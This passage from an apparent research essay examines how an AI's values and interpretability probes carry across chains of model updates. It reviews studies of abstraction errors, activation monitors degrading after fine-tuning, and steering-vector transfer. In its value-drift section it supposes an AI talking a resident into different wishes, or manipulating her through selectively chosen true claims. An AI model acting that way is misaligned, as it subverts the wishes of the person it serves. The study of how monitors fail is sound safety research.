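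An explicit utility function under (a) doesn't change like this, because U stays in A_0's terms. Policy (c) makes this change more likely, since each rewriting is an opportunity to simplify U. But Ngo is mainly concerned with systems that acquire their values through training, where the values are entangled with the world model and there may be no separate U to preserve. He doesn't think the process has to end badly, since it might turn concern for a few people into concern for many. He also expects AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more room to store complicated values. In the opposite process, an agent that values resources in general comes to value only money, because money was the only resource in its training.

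### Drift and legitimate change

People also revise their models of the world, and sometimes their values change as a result. Armstrong imagines that Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour, or that Charles Babbage had built one to protect women in the Victorian sense. A perfect chain of abstractions would have preserved both goals to the present day.

Some changes don't affect the values. If the resident gets used to cooler rooms and is comfortable at 16 degrees, U can still give 10 points for comfort, and only the threshold in τ_1 is out of date.

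People can tell a change in their values from a fault in the translation by treating their own new model as another model with a map to A_0. Call the new model H and the map ρ, and let U′ be the utility function they now hold on H. If U′ = U∘ρ, they have learned more but still value the same things. Suppose instead that H adds the quality of the resident's sleep, and U′ gives 5 points for a good night. U∘ρ ignores sleep, so their values have changed, and they can see exactly where. This comparison requires a copy of U and A_0, which (c) discards.

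Whether the AI should follow the change is a separate question. The table applies four possible criteria to a home that ends up at 16 degrees although the resident once wanted 18.

| Reason for the change | Keep the original values | Follow current wishes | Accept only corrections of fact | Ask whether her earlier self would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two maps are each off by 1 degree | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
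| She learns that she sleeps better in a cool room | Reject | Accept | Accept | Probably accept |
| She decides that heating is wasteful, without learning any new facts | Reject | Accept | Reject | Depends on her reasons |
| The AI talks her into it to save wood | Reject | Accept | Reject | Probably reject |

All four reject a faulty translation, so people can correct that kind of drift before they agree on anything else. The four disagree about changes in the resident herself.

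Keeping the original values is the easiest criterion to apply, but people would find it the hardest to live with, as Homer's AI illustrates. Following a resident's current wishes avoids this problem but gives the AI a motive to change them, since a resident who asks for less is easier to satisfy. People could exclude changes that the AI caused, but an AI that runs someone's home influences her in many ordinary ways, and it would be hard to say which of these count as causing a change.

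Accepting only corrections of fact is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people should aim for what they would want if they knew all the facts. It rules out manipulation by false claims, though the AI might still manipulate people by choosing which true ones to mention. It also rules out moral arguments that don't depend on new facts, unless people also accept what they would conclude after further thought. Accepting those conclusions brings back much of the uncertainty, because they may depend on who makes the arguments and in what order.

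The last criterion builds in some of Ngo's conservatism. An early version of an AI would find a goal such as covering the universe in one kind of molecule alien, and would refuse it. But earlier selves can also be wrong. Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at where each way of extrapolating people's values leads, and reject any that are horrifying. He then objects that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to see how little later generations would value a glorious death in battle.

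## What has been tested on simulated systems and neural networks

Any policy people choose depends on maps that work in practice. Researchers have tested many single links in simulated systems and neural networks. A few have applied two or three transfers in a row, but none of the studies below carried human values along a chain.

### Ten simulated systems

Méloux and colleagues proved that the average error of composed abstractions is at most the sum of the individual average errors. They also built a benchmark of ten systems whose correct high-level explanations are already known, including a logic circuit, a population of predators and prey, a gene network from fly embryos, and a small neural network compiled from a known program. For each system, they paired a fine model with a coarse one and built the map between them by hand. They then produced invalid abstractions by breaking the fine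 model, the coarse model, or the map. A good metric should give a valid abstraction an error of at most 0.10 and an invalid one an error of at least 0.15.

Of more than thirty metrics tested, only causal ones reliably separated valid from invalid abstractions. One test shows why comparing outputs isn't enough. The fine model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The invalid coarse model computes m = 3x and then z = 2m/3 + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so their outputs match for every x. But setting m to 6 gives z = 9 in the fine model and z = 7 in the coarse one. A utility function that depended on m would also get the wrong value of m from the coarse model for every x except 0.

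This was one of six small tests with deliberately subtle faults. The Causal Abstraction Error detected all six. Interchange intervention accuracy, a common test for neural networks, detected only two. Without interventions on the variables left out of the map, the Causal Abstraction Error missed two as well. In one of those, two omitted variables switch the output on whenever they differ, so nobody sees the fault until someone disturbs them. The case for testing omitted variables rests mostly on these small examples, because at most two of the ten main systems have any. (The paper's appendices disagree about whether the logic circuit is one of them.)

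For most systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect an invalid abstraction and for the score to stabilize, but the gas simulation needed more. It has 128 particles that attract each other at a distance and repel each other up close, and its coarse model is the ideal gas law. In the main version of the test, Méloux and colleagues set the volume and temperature, let the particles settle, and compare the measured pressure with the law's prediction.

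In a thin gas, the error was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the van der Waals equation, which refines that law by allowing for the particles' size and attraction. The paper calls the van der Waals equation slightly more faithful in most conditions, but its error was larger than the ideal gas law's in the other two versions of the test, which predict volume or temperature instead. Each figure comes from only 10 samples, so these differences may be noise.

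Both laws fail when the gas is dense. Above about nine times the original density, their errors are close to 1, although the map hasn't changed. An AI that compressed the gas would therefore break a link that had passed every test at low density.

Méloux and colleagues compare the van der Waals equation and the ideal gas law only with the particles, although the three could form a chain. Their one system with three levels is the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, which they simulate as transistors, logic gates and instructions. They test all three pairs of levels separately, including transistors against instructions. But every simulator outputs the same register values and every map leaves those values unchanged, so the composite map from transistors to instructions can't differ from the direct one. They prove a theorem about composition but don't compare a composite map's measured error with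 the errors of the maps that form it.

### Probes on updated networks

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. We can think of it as a rough map from the network to a human model with a single variable, such as whether a request is harmful. To build a chain of these maps, we need to know what happens to the probe when developers update the network.

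Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four concepts on two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of model update, for 2,520 tests in total. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

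Quantisation, which stores a network's weights less precisely, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, lowered it that much in 43% of tests, and in 54% when Duan applied it to a quantised network. After either kind of fine-tuning, about 14% of the probes had an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as a failure.

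The damage also depended on the concept. The table covers all the updates together.

| Concept | Median AUC before the update | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Request is harmful | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| Situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Request is unsafe and not just similar to an unsafe one | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

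Most of the information was still there, but the network represented it differently. New probes trained on the updated networks recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran both versions of the network on the same prompts, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. Applying the old probe through this map has the same form as a pulled-back utility, with the probe in place of U.

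Of the 216 probes tested, 111 needed the repair, and it worked for all of them. Duan's standard is lenient, since a probe could pass by regaining half of its lost AUC, but typical results were better. Probes for harmful requests reached AUCs between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching the two versions correctly.

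This is close to a test of one link in a chain of updates, but every update started from the original network, so no probe was tested across two successive updates. Small errors left after each repair could add up over a chain. For personal information, the repair recovered as little as 92% of an AUC loss of about 0.14, leaving an error of 0.011. If 20 successive updates each left an error of that size in the same direction, the AUC would fall from 0.855 to about 0.63. If the errors were random and independent, the typical change would be only about 0.05.

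Other studies follow a network through training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested a probe during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. When the probe was kept fixed, its score fell at every checkpoint (saved version of the network), from 0.864 to 0.714. When it was refitted at each checkpoint, its score still fell to 0.792, so refitting prevented only about half of the drop.

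Probes can last much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a model would do on benchmark questions. A probe trained at step 400,000 of Apertus-8B's training still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Another type of probe fell from an AUC of 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. Both studies reuse one old map on every later version rather than translating between successive versions, so they don't test a chain of translations either.

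How well a probe transfers also depends on where it reads the network. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between base models and versions with further training. The probes transferred with little change when they read activations at the text itself, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. A map may therefore still read a concept correctly in the input but misread it where the model uses it to answer.

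### Steering vectors and interventions

Probes only read activations, but causal abstraction also requires interventions to have the right effects. The nearest equivalent for interventions is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour.

Researchers reuse an old probe by translating the new model's activations back to the old model, but they reuse an old steering vector by translating it forward to the new model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits these two maps separately and notes that one is not the inverse of the other. Carrying both values and interventions across successive revisions this way would therefore mean checking two maps for each revision.

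*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted a linear map from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one, then used it to transfer steering vectors that make the model reply in a given language. The results formed two clusters, with the vectors for some languages transferring almost completely and those for others hardly at all. If an AI's values transferred this unevenly, a good average score could hide the complete loss of one of them.

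Transfer is also uneven among versions of the same model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them among the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One swap gave 74% of the improvement that a model got from its own vectors, while others gave about a third.

A map can also match activations closely but fail when used to intervene on a model. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) translated activations from one language model to another and inserted them into the second. The translations were accurate by the usual measure of fit, but they didn't help the second model answer multi-step questions, and replacing its own activations with them made its answers worse. Studies that measure only how closely activations match therefore leave half of the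 consistency equation untested.

### Several transfers in a row

The most encouraging result on composition comes from *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), which studied independently trained models that represent images and captions in a shared space, including CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA. Once the data were centred, translating between two models took little more than a rotation. A rotation fitted only to images also aligned the captions, and the maps stayed consistent when composed. One reason to expect this consistency is that rotations preserve distances, so no map in a chain magnifies the errors of the others. Unlike a rotation, however, an abstraction map usually discards some detail.

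*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (2026) had much less success. It composed a map from an image model to a text model with a map from that text model to a second one, fitting each map to just 20 matching pairs. The composite found the right caption for an image 0.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a direct map and 0.1% for guessing. The paper attributes this to the poor quality of the individual maps, so the result is weak evidence about how well good maps compose.

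Maps between networks can also be inconsistent around a loop. *Model Merging* (2026) considers methods that match the neurons of three networks, A, B and C, one pair at a time. Following the matches from A to B to C and back to A generally doesn't return every neuron to its starting place. The remedy is to construct the maps together, requiring every loop to return each neuron to where it started. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) instead maps each model to one shared reference, which makes the translation between any two models the same whichever path it takes.

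These methods would prevent the path-dependence described earlier, though not a swap of Alice and Bob that every path shares.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies composes maps between successive versions of one network and then tests both interventions and values. Researchers could do this with existing methods.

Researchers could start with written descriptions of heated homes, for which A_0 and U supply the right answers. The successive models could be 20 checkpoints from one training run, or one network fine-tuned 20 times on different tasks. Researchers would use labelled descriptions only once, to fit τ_1 from the first version's activations to the variables of A_0. For each later version, they would fit τ_k to the previous version's activations on shared, unlabelled prompts, as Duan did.

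They would then compare four ways of reading the human variables from the last version:

- the composite of all the maps,
- a single map fitted from the last version to the first, followed by τ_1,
- a new map to A_0, fitted with fresh labels,
- τ_1 applied to the new activations with no translation.

The first test would use interventions not used in the fitting. For example, researchers would edit the last version's activations to represent a warmer room and check whether its answers about the resident change as A_0 predicts. They would also disturb activations that the maps ignore. They would measure the errors in total variation and compare the composite's error with the sum of the links' errors, which is its theoretical upper bound if the tests match across levels.

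In the second test, people would judge which of two new outcomes is better, and researchers would count how often each pulled-back utility reverses that ranking. Some pairs should differ only in who benefits. For example, one outcome could give Alice a warm flat and Bob a cold one, and the other could do the reverse. Without such pairs, the test could miss a swap between the two people.

One useful control would be to replace a trained version with a randomly initialised network. If the maps still appear to work, they are flexible enough to fit anything, as in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. A second would be to use the first version at both ends of the chain. The correct composite map then leaves every activation unchanged, so any change must come from the maps.

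If the composite still matched the direct map after 20 updates, people would have some reason to trust policy (a), at least for gradual changes to one network. If it did worse, they could use the number of updates before it reversed too many rankings to estimate how often policy (d) needs a direct check. A harder version would switch to a different architecture partway through, since the links are most likely to fail when one network replaces another.
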